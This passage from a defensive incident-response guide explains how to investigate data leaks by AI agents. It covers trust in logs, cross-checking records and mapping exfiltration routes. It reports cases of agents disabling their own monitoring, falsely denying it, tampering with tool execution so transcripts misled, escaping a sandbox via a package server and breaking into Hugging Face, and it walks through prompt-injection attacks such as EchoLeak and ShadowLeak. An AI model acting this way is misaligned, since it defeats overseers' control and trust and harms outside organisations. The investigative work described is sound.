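The recommendations do not specify how long to keep records. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period that organisations can extend when an investigation requires it, and longer storage for agents in riskier settings, such as those helping with financial decisions. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Amazon Web Services suggests checking whether logs are kept for longer than the organisation usually takes to detect an incident.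 If detection takes 45 days, logs kept for 30 days will normally have been deleted before anyone looks for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also offer some customers "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider normally stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a fuller investigation impossible. Customers with very sensitive data have good reason to sign such an agreement, but those who do should keep their own complete logs.

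OpenTelemetry's default protects privacy during normal operation, while the default that Ezell and colleagues propose helps investigators after an incident. Separate storage with tight access controls does both reasonably well, but it costs money and gives the company another database to secure.

### A gap in Copilot's audit log

An organisation that has turned on every log can still have a gap it doesn't know about. Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record which files Microsoft 365 Copilot opens when it summarises a company's documents. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who worked at the security company Pistachio, found that when he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log did not show the access.

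Korman's own account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes the log as empty in such cases. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a narrower gap, in which the audit event exists but lacks the file's name. If so, a responder could establish that someone had used Copilot but not what it had read.

Korman found the vulnerability by accident when he tried to trigger log entries for a product test and noticed that some didn't appear. Ordinary users could have caused the same gap without meaning to. He later learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the vulnerability a year earlier. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August 2025 and that it didn't plan to inform customers. For Copilot activity before that date, a file's absence from the log is not evidence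 that Copilot didn't open it.

Changes to an agent's settings can go unrecorded too. Datadog Security Labs found that some changes in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, produced no audit events even though Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Responders who reconstruct an agent's settings from that log could get them wrong, so they should copy the settings directly.

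To look for such gaps, responders can perform the action on a test account and check whether the expected entry appears. They should word the request several ways, because the gap Korman found depended on the phrasing. The test shows only how the software behaves now. Korman reported the problem on 4 July, and Copilot's behaviour had changed by 10 July.

### Which records the agent could have altered

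Dehghantanha asks whether investigators can trust an agent's logs after an attack, since an attacker may try to cover their tracks. Responders can rank the records by how easily the agent could have written or changed them, starting with the hardest to alter:

1. Logs at outside organisations where the agent had no control over the records, such as the AI provider or the recipient.
2. Proxy, DNS, network-flow and audit logs in storage that the agent's accounts couldn't change.
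3. Tool-call logs written by the agent's own application.
4. Files, notes and command histories in the agent's sandbox or memory.
5. The agent's own statements, including its reasoning text and final report.

This ranking accounts only for interference by the agent. If the recipient stole the data, its log may be false even if the agent could not have altered it.

A record's reliability also depends on the agent's effective permissions at the time. If the agent used a database administrator's account that could delete audit entries, the database log is no more reliable than a file in the sandbox. The same is true of a tool-call log if the agent could run code on the machine that stored it. Responders can check for both kinds of access in the permission settings they copied.

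An agent can also prevent a record from being created. NDTV carried a report in October 2026 that OpenAI had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. In such cases, every surviving entry may be accurate, so responders need to look for periods with no entries.

Even a log that the agent couldn't alter may contain text the agent wrote. If an agent uploads customer records under the file name "public-report", the proxy may record that name. The time, destination and size come from the proxy, so responders can rely on them more than on the name.

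An agent's own account is the least trustworthy record because the model generates it from the context, and it can be wrong about actions that other records document. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that an agent falsely denied removing a safety monitor. Ezell and colleagues note a similar weakness in the reasoning text a model produces before it acts, which doesn't always match the reasoning behind the action.

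Responders can still use an agent's statements about its actions as leads. If the agent reports uploading a file to a certain site, they can search the proxy log for that site. They have to search just as thoroughly when it reports sending nothing.

### Matching tool calls with network records

Responders can check records from different systems against each other. Every outbound tool call should have a matching network record, and vice versa. If the tool sends its call identifier with the request, they can match the records by that identifier. Otherwise, they compare time, destination and size, after correcting for any difference between the two systems' clocks. For tools that ran on the AI provider's servers, they need the provider's records.

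In the invented case, the company's tool-call log lists 211 web fetches, with the time and site of each but not the text sent. The proxy logged 212 requests. The totals suggest a single discrepancy, but when responders match the entries one by one they find 210 pairs and three entries left over:

| Unmatched entry | What is missing | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 14:21, proxy request of 8 kB to the new address | A tool call | The fetch tool automatically repeated its 14:20 request; code in the sandbox reached the proxy; the log lost a call |
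| 14:26, tool call to fetch a help page | A proxy request | The tool used a saved copy; the call failed early; the request left by another route |
| 14:33, proxy request to a familiar site | A tool call | The site redirected an earlier fetch to a second address |

Responders settle two of these quickly. The fetch tool's records show that it used a saved copy of the help page at 14:26, and the site's reply to the previous request shows the redirect at 14:33. The 14:21 request remains unmatched. It is the same size as the request a minute earlier, so it is plausibly an automatic repeat, but the fetch tool doesn't log repeats.

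If a network record matches no entry in the tool-call log, the traffic could have come from one of the agent's tools, from code the agent wrote, or from another program on the same machine. Responders have to identify the program that opened the connection before they attribute the traffic to the agent.

A tool call with no matching network record often has a harmless explanation, such as a result read from a saved copy or a request that failed before it left the machine. But the request may also have gone out by a route nobody was logging. Responders should treat that possibility as more urgent, because data could still be leaving the same way.

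A matched pair shows that the agent made a request and that traffic left. The company's 14:10 and 14:20 requests to the new address both match web fetches, so the agent itself contacted that address at least twice. The matches don't show what the requests contained or why the agent made them.

The cross-check also can't find traffic that neither system recorded, such as any DNS lookups from the sandbox. That gap limits how firmly the company can rule out an exposure.

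## Mapping where the agent could have sent the data

Responders can use the permissions and network rules that applied at the time of the incident to list every route the agent could have used to send data. The logs can't provide a complete list because some traffic leaves no record.

Responders can map the routes the data could have taken before they know why the agent acted. A rule of thumb from Microsoft is that a model's mistake or a prompt injection can make an agent do anything it could do at a user's request, so the possible routes are the same whatever the cause.

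### The map as a graph

The map is a directed graph, in which arrows connect points that represent data sources, the agent's context, its tools, the accounts those tools use, and recipients. An arrow means that the effective permissions allowed data to pass from one point to the next. One path might run from a customer database through a query tool into the context, then through a web fetch tool to an outside website. Accounts get their own points because several tools often share one, so a single account with overly broad permissions can open many paths.

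Permissions change, so each arrow must also show the period when it was open. A recipient is within reach of a piece of data if a path leads from the context to the recipient and every step on it could have occurred, in order, after the agent read the data. If the agent read the data at time t₀ and the path has k arrows, this means there are times t₀ ≤ t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … ≤ tₖ such that the i-th arrow was open at tᵢ.

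To check this by hand, responders work out the earliest time the data could have arrived at each point. For example, suppose an agent reads a salary list at 10:00 and can write to a shared folder until 11:00, and a contractor could open that folder until 09:45. The arrows form a complete path from the list to the contractor, but the contractor lost access before the list could have arrived. If the contractor regained access at 15:00 and the list was still in the folder, the list could have reached the contractor from 15:00, long after the agent's session.

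Responders should mark each arrow on the map as open, closed or unknown. They should mark an arrow closed only if a record or a test shows that it was, and unknown if they have only documentation. They should keep paths that include unknown arrows on the map.

Dehghantanha draws a similar graph for attacks. It starts from text that an attacker controls, and each arrow is labeled with the attacker's technique and the conditions that technique requires. For investigating an exposure, it is better to start from the data, because that also covers leaks with no attacker.

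### Drawing the arrows

The work goes in this order:

1. List every account and token the agent could use.
2. Reconstruct what each one allowed at the time of the incident.
3. Sort the tools by whether they read private data, take in outside text, or can send.
4. Add the network rules for the place where each tool ran.
5. Follow the paths through other agents, shared memory and permitted services that forward data.

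The list of tokens should include any the agent could have found, as well as those its developers gave it. For example, NordLayer's coding assistant read production passwords in a configuration file. If an agent can also run code with network access, it can use such a password to log in to a system that none of its official tools connects to.

To reconstruct the permissions at the time of the incident, responders work backward from the settings they copied, reversing each later change recorded in the audit log. Suppose a folder is private today, and the log shows that an administrator made it private at 16:00. If the incident happened at 14:00 that day, the folder was public at the time. An account can also gain rights through a group or a role, so its own settings page may not list everything it could do.

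Permissions on the original documents don't always apply to copies. Many agents find documents through a search index, which holds text copied from the originals. Dehghantanha warns that an index without its own access checks can return documents the user isn't entitled to open. The map should therefore show the index separately, since it may allow wider access than the documents themselves.

Responders also need to know whether the agent's permissions restrict it to certain rows or only to certain tables. PostgreSQL can restrict access by row, but someone has to set this up, and an agent that needs one customer's record often has permission to read the whole table. Park uses PostgreSQL as his example in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article for the security company TrendAI, but his claim that role-based permissions limit which tables an agent can touch and not which rows is too general.

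### The lethal trifecta

For sorting the tools, a useful guide comes from the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, such as web pages or emails
- the ability to communicate externally

If an agent has all three capabilities, a prompt injection can make it find private data and send it to the attacker. One tool may supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's connector for agents, which could read issues filed by strangers, open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes that other people may be able to read).

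Responders have to apply the test to all of the agent's tools together. An agent with a read-only email tool and a web tool that never touches company files has the whole trifecta, even though each tool looks safe by itself. Responders should also count outside text from earlier sessions if the agent could have saved it to memory.

The trifecta is a test for whether someone could have stolen data through prompt injection. An agent can expose data with only access to private data and a way to send it, as in the PixelLeak cases, where nobody had to plant an instruction.

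The ability to send data is the hardest of the three to judge. Willison calls the ways to do it "almost limitless" and counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or give the user a link to click. He lists 14 AI products in which researchers found flaws of this kind between April 2023 and February 2025, starting with ChatGPT. The vendors usually fixed these flaws by blocking the route through which data could leave, so responders need to know whether a fix came before or after their incident.

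### Routes that responders overlook

A request can start on the organisation's own systems, the AI provider's servers, the user's device or another company's servers. Each place has its own network rules and logs, so responders have to find out where each route starts before they look for records of its use.

| Route | How it can carry data | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The site receives the full address, including any data inside it | Tool-call log, if it includes arguments; proxy log, if the proxy decrypts traffic |
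| Search query | The search company receives the text of the query | Tool-call log; records of the search company or AI provider |
| Image in an answer | The user's software requests the image from an address that contains data | Saved answer; traffic log for the user's device |
| Link preview | A chat service fetches a link whose address contains data | Saved message; the chat company's records |
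| Name lookup | The name can contain data | DNS log of the server that received the lookup |
| Package download | The request can carry data, and so can code that runs during installation | Command history in the sandbox; proxy log |
| Telemetry | Software sends usage and crash reports to its maker, sometimes with pieces of text or files | Network-flow log; the maker's records |
| Model provider | The provider receives the context each time the application calls the model | The application's log of model requests; the provider's records |

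Telemetry and transfers to the model provider involve no tool call, so even a complete tool-call log would omit them. A package download does start with a tool call, but the log may contain only the install command and omit any further requests the package makes.

### Web addresses and search queries

To request a web page, a tool has to send the page's address to the website. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses they receive. If the address contains a customer's name, the site's owner can read the name in the log. Even if the site returns an error because no such page exists, it has already received the name.

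*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this route. The agent had a tool for retrieving web pages and an internal knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional project. The user asked it to summarize a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions in white text on a white background. An attack succeeded if the agent looked up the secret and then requested an address containing it from the researchers' server, which would log the secret.

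They wrote 89 sets of instructions and tried each in 12 versions, for a total of 1,068 attempts per model. The success rate was 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4 and 29.1% for the next most vulnerable model, Inception's Mercury. It was zero for several others, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Larger models were not consistently safer.

These rates are weak evidence about a particular agent in late 2026. The companies have since released newer models, and the test agent had no protection beyond the model's own training. Rall and colleagues also tried each version only once, and a model may respond differently to the same text the next time.

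The route exists whatever the rates are. A model that refused all 1,068 attempts still had a tool that could send the secret, and a differently worded attack or an ordinary mistake might have led the model to use it. Responders should therefore keep the arrow on the map however well the model resists attacks. Its resistance affects how likely the agent was to use the route.

Responders need to know whether their agent's web tool could open pages or only submit queries to a search engine. A tool that opens pages can send data to any website, while one that only submits queries sends it to the search company, which may still not be authorised to have it. The tool in the study retrieved pages, although the paper's title refers to web search.

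### When someone displays the answer

Even if an agent has no tool that can contact an outside server, the text of its answer can lead the user's software to contact one. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a vulnerability found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A malicious email could make Copilot fetch information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link as invisible characters. The data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in Amazon Q for Business by no longer displaying links.

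EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Copilot a year later, needed no click. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the chain:

1. An attacker sends an employee an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
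3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts an image in its answer, with sensitive data in the image's address. Its output filter removes ordinary outside links but misses the format of this one.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically when it displays the answer.
5. The software blocks images from unfamiliar sites but permits a Microsoft Teams preview service, which fetches other addresses on request. That service passes the request to the attacker's server.

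Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a responder who looked only for sending tools would have found no way for the data to leave. The path led from Copilot's context to its answer, then through the employee's software and the Teams service to the attacker. The network rules allowed each request because the employee's device contacted only Microsoft.

A company's traffic log would therefore have shown a connection to a familiar Microsoft domain. To find the attacker's address, responders would have needed the saved answer or a proxy that decrypts traffic and records full addresses. According to Reddy and Gujral, the attacker's own log would have shown a request from Microsoft's servers or from the victim's network address.

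Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both scores describe what an attacker could have done. They are a reason to include this path on the map for a Copilot incident that happened before the fix, but they aren't evidence that data left.

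Chat services create a similar path. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone pastes into a chat, to show a title and a preview image. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that a preview makes the same type of request as a click. If the link contains data, the data can leave as soon as the agent's message appears. Apps that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages, so responders should check whether the agent's app had done so at the time.

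### When the request starts at the provider

In EchoLeak, the employee's device at least made a request that the company could have logged. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that gathers information from the web and from accounts the user has connected. Radware connected the agent to a Gmail inbox and sent the inbox an email with hidden instructions. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the agent found an employee's name and address in another message, then opened an outside URL that contained both.

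The agent's browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers and the data left from there, so the customer's web gateway and the monitoring software on the user's computer had nothing to record. Even complete logs of the customer's network would not have shown the transfer, and the user saw nothing unusual on the screen.

Responders would have to look for it in OpenAI's session records or in the attacker's server log. The malicious email might still be in the inbox, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had followed its instructions. Searching the requested addresses for the employee's name would have missed the transfer, because the agent had encoded the details first. Responders should search for common encodings of the data as well as the plain text.

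A provider's network rules can also differ between routes. Radware found that OpenAI limited the sites from which ChatGPT could display images, but saw no comparable limit on the addresses that Deep Research could open. A responder who knew about the image restriction might have wrongly assumed that it also applied to Deep Research.

Radware says the final version of its attack worked every time, but it doesn't give the number of tests, and it sells a product for protecting agents. The route itself isn't in dispute. Radware reported it in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and on 3 September OpenAI acknowledged the vulnerability and marked it resolved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the finding was not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

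OpenAI's Safe Url check covers this kind of transfer, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research. When it detects that a request would send a third party something the agent learned in the conversation, it either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A detected request could therefore have sent the data only if the user agreed, so responders should ask the user what they approved.

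### Other agents, shared memory and permitted services

The Teams service in EchoLeak was a permitted destination that forwarded data elsewhere. A permitted destination can also expose data directly, if outsiders can read what the agent writes there. Park describes an agent that sorts support tickets under strict network limits. An attacker files a ticket with hidden instructions, and the agent copies every authentication token from the company's database into a public comment thread. The agent uses only its own account and approved tools, and never contacts an unfamiliar server.

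Park says the scenario isn't hypothetical, because people had downloaded the vulnerable database connector behind one like it more than 100,000 times. Many companies may therefore have had this path, but the download count doesn't show how many lost data through it. Responders should map every place where the agent could write, such as tickets, wikis, calendars and shared documents, and list everyone who could read each one.

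When an agent can hand work to a second agent, the second agent's tools and accounts belong on the map too. Willison (2025) reports a demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A malicious web guide led the Gemini model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace, then send them to the attacker's site through a separate browser agent. Responders who listed only the main agent's direct tools could have missed the browser.

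Shared memory can carry data into a session that takes place days later. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a confidential revenue forecast to memory in one session, then retrieves it in another session three days later and puts it in a report. Each session looks harmless on its own. Anyone who can read the report can read the forecast, although the agent had no way to send it to them on the first day.

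If the agent saved data in a memory note, later sessions can read it and may be able to send it elsewhere until someone deletes the note. Responders therefore have to list every later session that could have read the note, including sessions by other agents and other users, and map the tools each session had for sending data.

### What information-flow tracking adds

An agent with a web fetch tool can reach the whole public internet, which has too many possible recipients to investigate one at a time. Information-flow tracking can narrow them down. The software around the agent labels each piece of data, passes the label on to anything the agent derives from that data, and checks the label before a tool acts.

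One such system is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft. A confidentiality label in FIDES can be the set of people allowed to read the data. If the agent combines a document that A, B and C may read with one that B, C and D may read, only people in both sets may read the result:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

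Before a tool sends the result, FIDES checks that every recipient is in that set, and blocks the call otherwise. It would allow an email to B but block one addressed to both B and D. If a system enforced this rule during the incident, responders could mark the arrows to recipients outside the set as closed for the tools the rule covered.

This check limits where the data can go, but Costa and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't stop a prompt injection from steering the agent. A separate label records whether data came from a trusted source, and another rule can block important actions once untrusted text has influenced them. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. They counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent without checks and none against FIDES with its checks on. The protection also reduced how many office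 tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking, from 75% for the basic agent to 59% for FIDES.

FIDES leaves some routes open. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something from its choices, even if no labelled text leaves. The timing and size of network traffic can also reveal information. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not answers to the user or requests to the model. A designer would have to extend the check to answers to cover the path in EchoLeak, which began with one, and to model requests to cover transfers to the model provider.

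Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), FIDES records the labels and the decision for each tool call, so responders can see which data flows it checked. But if a developer forgets to label a tool's output, FIDES treats it as trusted and public, and private data from that tool could then pass every check. Developers can also let a person approve a call that FIDES would otherwise block, so responders need the approvals as well as the rules.

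*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, describes a related approach called CaMeL, which separates control flow (which steps the agent takes) from data flow (the content it handles). CaMeL also restricts how outside data can influence the agent's behaviour. If the separation held during an incident, hidden text in a ticket should not have been able to add a new sending step, so responders could concentrate on the steps that the user's request had called for.

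Many systems attach no labels, so Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, which reconstructs the flows from logs afterwards. It produces a graph with a point for each tool call the agent made and arrows showing where data came from, with a confidence estimate for each arrow. It keeps this information when the agent saves data to memory, so it can follow the revenue forecast from one session to the next.

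Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and FIDES on 400 of their own scenarios. NeuroTaint scored 0.93 and FIDES 0.52 on F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses real flows or reports false ones. The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the scenarios include indirect influences that FIDES isn't meant to catch. They also criticise FIDES for flagging any path from a web page to a report, even if no sensitive content moved along it. That behaviour is correct for mapping reach, since responders want every path the data could have taken. NeuroTaint is more useful afterwards, for narrowing the map to the paths the data actually took. It needs a full session log and can't find transfers that are missing from the log.

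### The support agent's map

The invented support agent had no information-flow tracking, so the company has to map its reach by hand. Responders begin by sorting its five tools:

| Tool | Reads private data | Takes in outside text | Can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query the database | Yes | Yes, in fields that customers fill in | No |
| Fetch web pages | No | Yes | Yes, to any public website |
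| Send email | No | No | Yes, to company addresses |
| Run code | Only what the agent passes to it | Unknown | Unknown |

Together, the tools provide all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so an attacker could have used a prompt injection in a ticket to steal customer records.

Next the responders check the accounts. The ticket system lets staff post replies that customers can read, so if the agent's token had allowed posting, the agent could have sent data to any customer. The settings they copied show that the token allowed only reading, so they mark that arrow as closed. They also find that staff see the agent's output as plain text, which rules out images and link previews as ways to send data.

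The map for the 1,200 customer records starts at 14:12, when the query returned them:

| Path from the context | Recipient | State after 14:12 | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch → proxy | Any public website, including the new address | Open | Proxy log and tool-call log |
| Email tool → mail server | Company mailboxes | Open | Mail server's log |
| Model request | The model provider | Open | Provider's records |
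| Sandbox → name lookup | Whoever runs the name server for a domain | Unknown | Nowhere, because the company kept no DNS log |
| Sandbox → proxy | Any public website | Unknown | Proxy log, but not which program made the request |
| Sandbox → direct connection | Any internet address | Unknown | Network-flow log, if one covered the sandbox |

The agent's emails could have left the company if a mailbox forwarded them. The responders check the forwarding rules for that afternoon and find none that sent mail outside, so the emails could have reached only colleagues. Some colleagues may not be authorised to see the 1,200 customers' details, and emailing the details to them would still be an exposure. The model provider is an authorised recipient only if the company's contract and internal approval cover customer records.

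The order of events limits what each request could have contained. The proxy logged the first request to the new address at 14:10, two minutes before the query returned the customer records. That request could not have carried the records if the two systems' clocks agree to within two minutes and the agent had no earlier copy in memory. But the agent had read the ticket at 14:05, so the request could have carried its text. The requests at 14:20 and 14:21 could have carried either.

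The other 209 proxy requests went to addresses the company had seen before. The agent could also have sent the records to any of these addresses it contacted after 14:12. EchoLeak used a familiar Microsoft domain, and a stranger can have an account on a familiar file-sharing site. The responders should check the new address first, then the familiar ones contacted after 14:12.

The agent could have copied the customer records into a program and run it in the sandbox, so the arrow into the sandbox is open. The arrows out are unknown because the only evidence that the sandbox was offline is its documentation. Package downloads and telemetry would need the same network access, so their arrows are unknown too. The company has no DNS log, so it can mark the arrow for name lookups as closed only by showing that lookups from the sandbox could not have reached the internet.

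## Checking that the network limits were real

A map drawn from settings and documentation can include only the routes that somebody knew about. It will be too small if a block that everyone relied on was never in place, if the block worked but a permitted service could forward traffic elsewhere, or if the agent picked up an account that the map doesn't list. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been closed. Anthropic had left the path open, and OpenAI's agents broke through an existing limit.

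### An open path that nobody knew about

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations, tests in which a model tries to break into computer systems. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have had internet access. In six of them, the model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

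Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to find information hidden on another machine. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation and had no internet access. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the environment. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines online, and neither company knew this until the review.

| Model | Runs | What it reached |
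|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A company's login credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A security company's credentials, which the model then used to get into more of that company's systems |
| An internal research model | 1 | One company's internet-facing application, after the model had scanned about 9,000 targets |

Mythos 5 got its credentials by publishing a malicious software package, which stayed on a public registry for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security company's scanner installed the package automatically, and the model had no prior information about that company.

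All of this data belonged to outsiders. The evaluation machines had no access to Anthropic's customer data or sensitive internal systems, so a responder who started by listing the sensitive data on hand would have found nothing to trace. If an agent could reach the internet, responders also have to list the data it collected there.

Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. This doesn't measure how often the network limits failed, because a run with an open path wouldn't count towards the six if the model never looked outside the exercise.

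Anthropic discovered the misconfiguration after OpenAI disclosed an escape of its own on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its records for anything similar. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day of the search and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified all three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic says that checking every internet path before the tests began, and monitoring the logs as they ran, would have helped it find the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything.

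The models' own statements would have been unreliable evidence of whether they were online. Mythos 5 reached the real internet but concluded that it was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for websites' identities), which were genuine. A responder who searched the transcripts for a model saying that it was online could have missed that run.

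The July review also missed some runs. Anthropic reported in September that it had found another set of runs with internet access when it gathered transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. The incident was about seven months old by then.

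Anthropic then searched more widely, through about 481 million transcripts. The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or just under 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or greater severity. This is good but not conclusive evidence that there were no other serious incidents, because Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning could lead one of the company's new monitors to conclude that the environment was simulated.

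The wider search is the better model for responders. If they examine only the runs they believe could have been online, and they are wrong about the network, they may skip runs that did have access.

### A limit that the agents broke

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

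The environment gave the agents no direct internet access. They could install software packages through a server inside OpenAI's network, which fetched them from public registries and kept copies. OpenAI adds in its August 2026 technical report that some workloads could also read web pages through a centrally controlled cache. A careful map would therefore have shown an arrow from the sandbox to the package server and another from that server to the registries, but none to the rest of the internet.

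From 8 July the agents reached the rest of the internet through the package server. When one agent tried to connect directly on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and the agent got out through the server. The direct route was closed, as documented, but a service the agents were allowed to use had wider access than they did. OpenAI had "tested and validated" the sandbox, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the agents got past it using flaws in the package software that were unknown at the time.

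OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server; around this time an internal team sees disallowed internet access |
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network; responders trace it to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has administrator-level control of the package server, and take it offline |
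| 6 July | A rebuilt server goes online, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it fail |
| 8 July | An agent reaches an outside website again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI agent |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity on accounts connected with the package server |
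| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to its own tests |

The rebuilt server's route was open again within 36 hours, although the three failed attempts would have suggested it was closed.

The agents also used accounts that belonged to other people. In an update to its first notice, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services as part of the Hugging Face incident, and a few more in other evaluations. The agents used one of the four to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the break-in. The agents had found publicly exposed login details for these accounts. They also used ordinary web services, such as sites for pasting text or taking screenshots of pages, without breaking into any accounts there.

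The owner of each of these accounts may be able to open whatever the agents stored there, so each owner is added to the map as a recipient. The agents may also have exposed the owners' own data, including data in the two accounts they only read.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

Hugging Face was able to establish what the agents had done without knowing who ran them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials, although the company did not yet know which model was responsible. Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later timeline at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its own platform's logs.

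Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, so the number of actions is a poor measure of how much data the agents reached. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected to this kind of test, along with some operational records of search queries. OpenAI adds that the agents took production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories belonging to Hugging Face. They also put some private data into public repositories.

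OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests 12 days after the agents regained internet access and a week after the intrusion ended. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took about a day to make the link. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files saved from one of the outside accounts, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the same account, and the name of OpenAI's package server, in its own investigation.

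OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

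OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another as well as from the internet. Determining what any one agent could have exposed would have had to include checking the other 1,200, because an agent could pass data it obtained to another that had found a way onto the internet.

The investigation supports OpenAI's account of how the agents behaved. It did not assess the extent of the compromise or check OpenAI's technical report, so it does not support OpenAI's account of which data the agents reached. OpenAI also supplied the data used in the investigation. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

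They also found that in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had tampered with the system that carried out their tool calls, so the transcript could show one command while another ran. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This seems to conflict with the altered transcripts, though the two reports may be about different logs.

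### Four checks

Responders should test any claim that the agent had "no network access", whether it appears in documentation, a vendor's contract or the agent's prompt. If the agent was deliberately given internet access, they can skip the test and mark the whole internet as reachable on the map. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 such access in a test where the model took unauthorised actions.

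**Responders should compare the map with observed traffic.** A single connection to a place the map shows as out of reach proves the map wrong. Responders should also look at traffic from before the incident, since an environment that reached the internet a month earlier may have had the same opening during the incident. They also need the logs of every permitted service that has more access than the agent. In the OpenAI case, traffic from the sandbox to the package server would have looked normal, and the outside connections began at the server. If there are no network logs, responders can search the transcripts for outside addresses, as Anthropic did, but an address in a transcript doesn't prove that the agent connected to it.

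**Test from an identical copy.** Responders can rebuild the environment from the copy they saved and try to send something out of it:

1. Put the copy on the same part of the network, with the same account and settings as the original.
2. Set up a website and a name server that the company owns, and log everything that reaches them.
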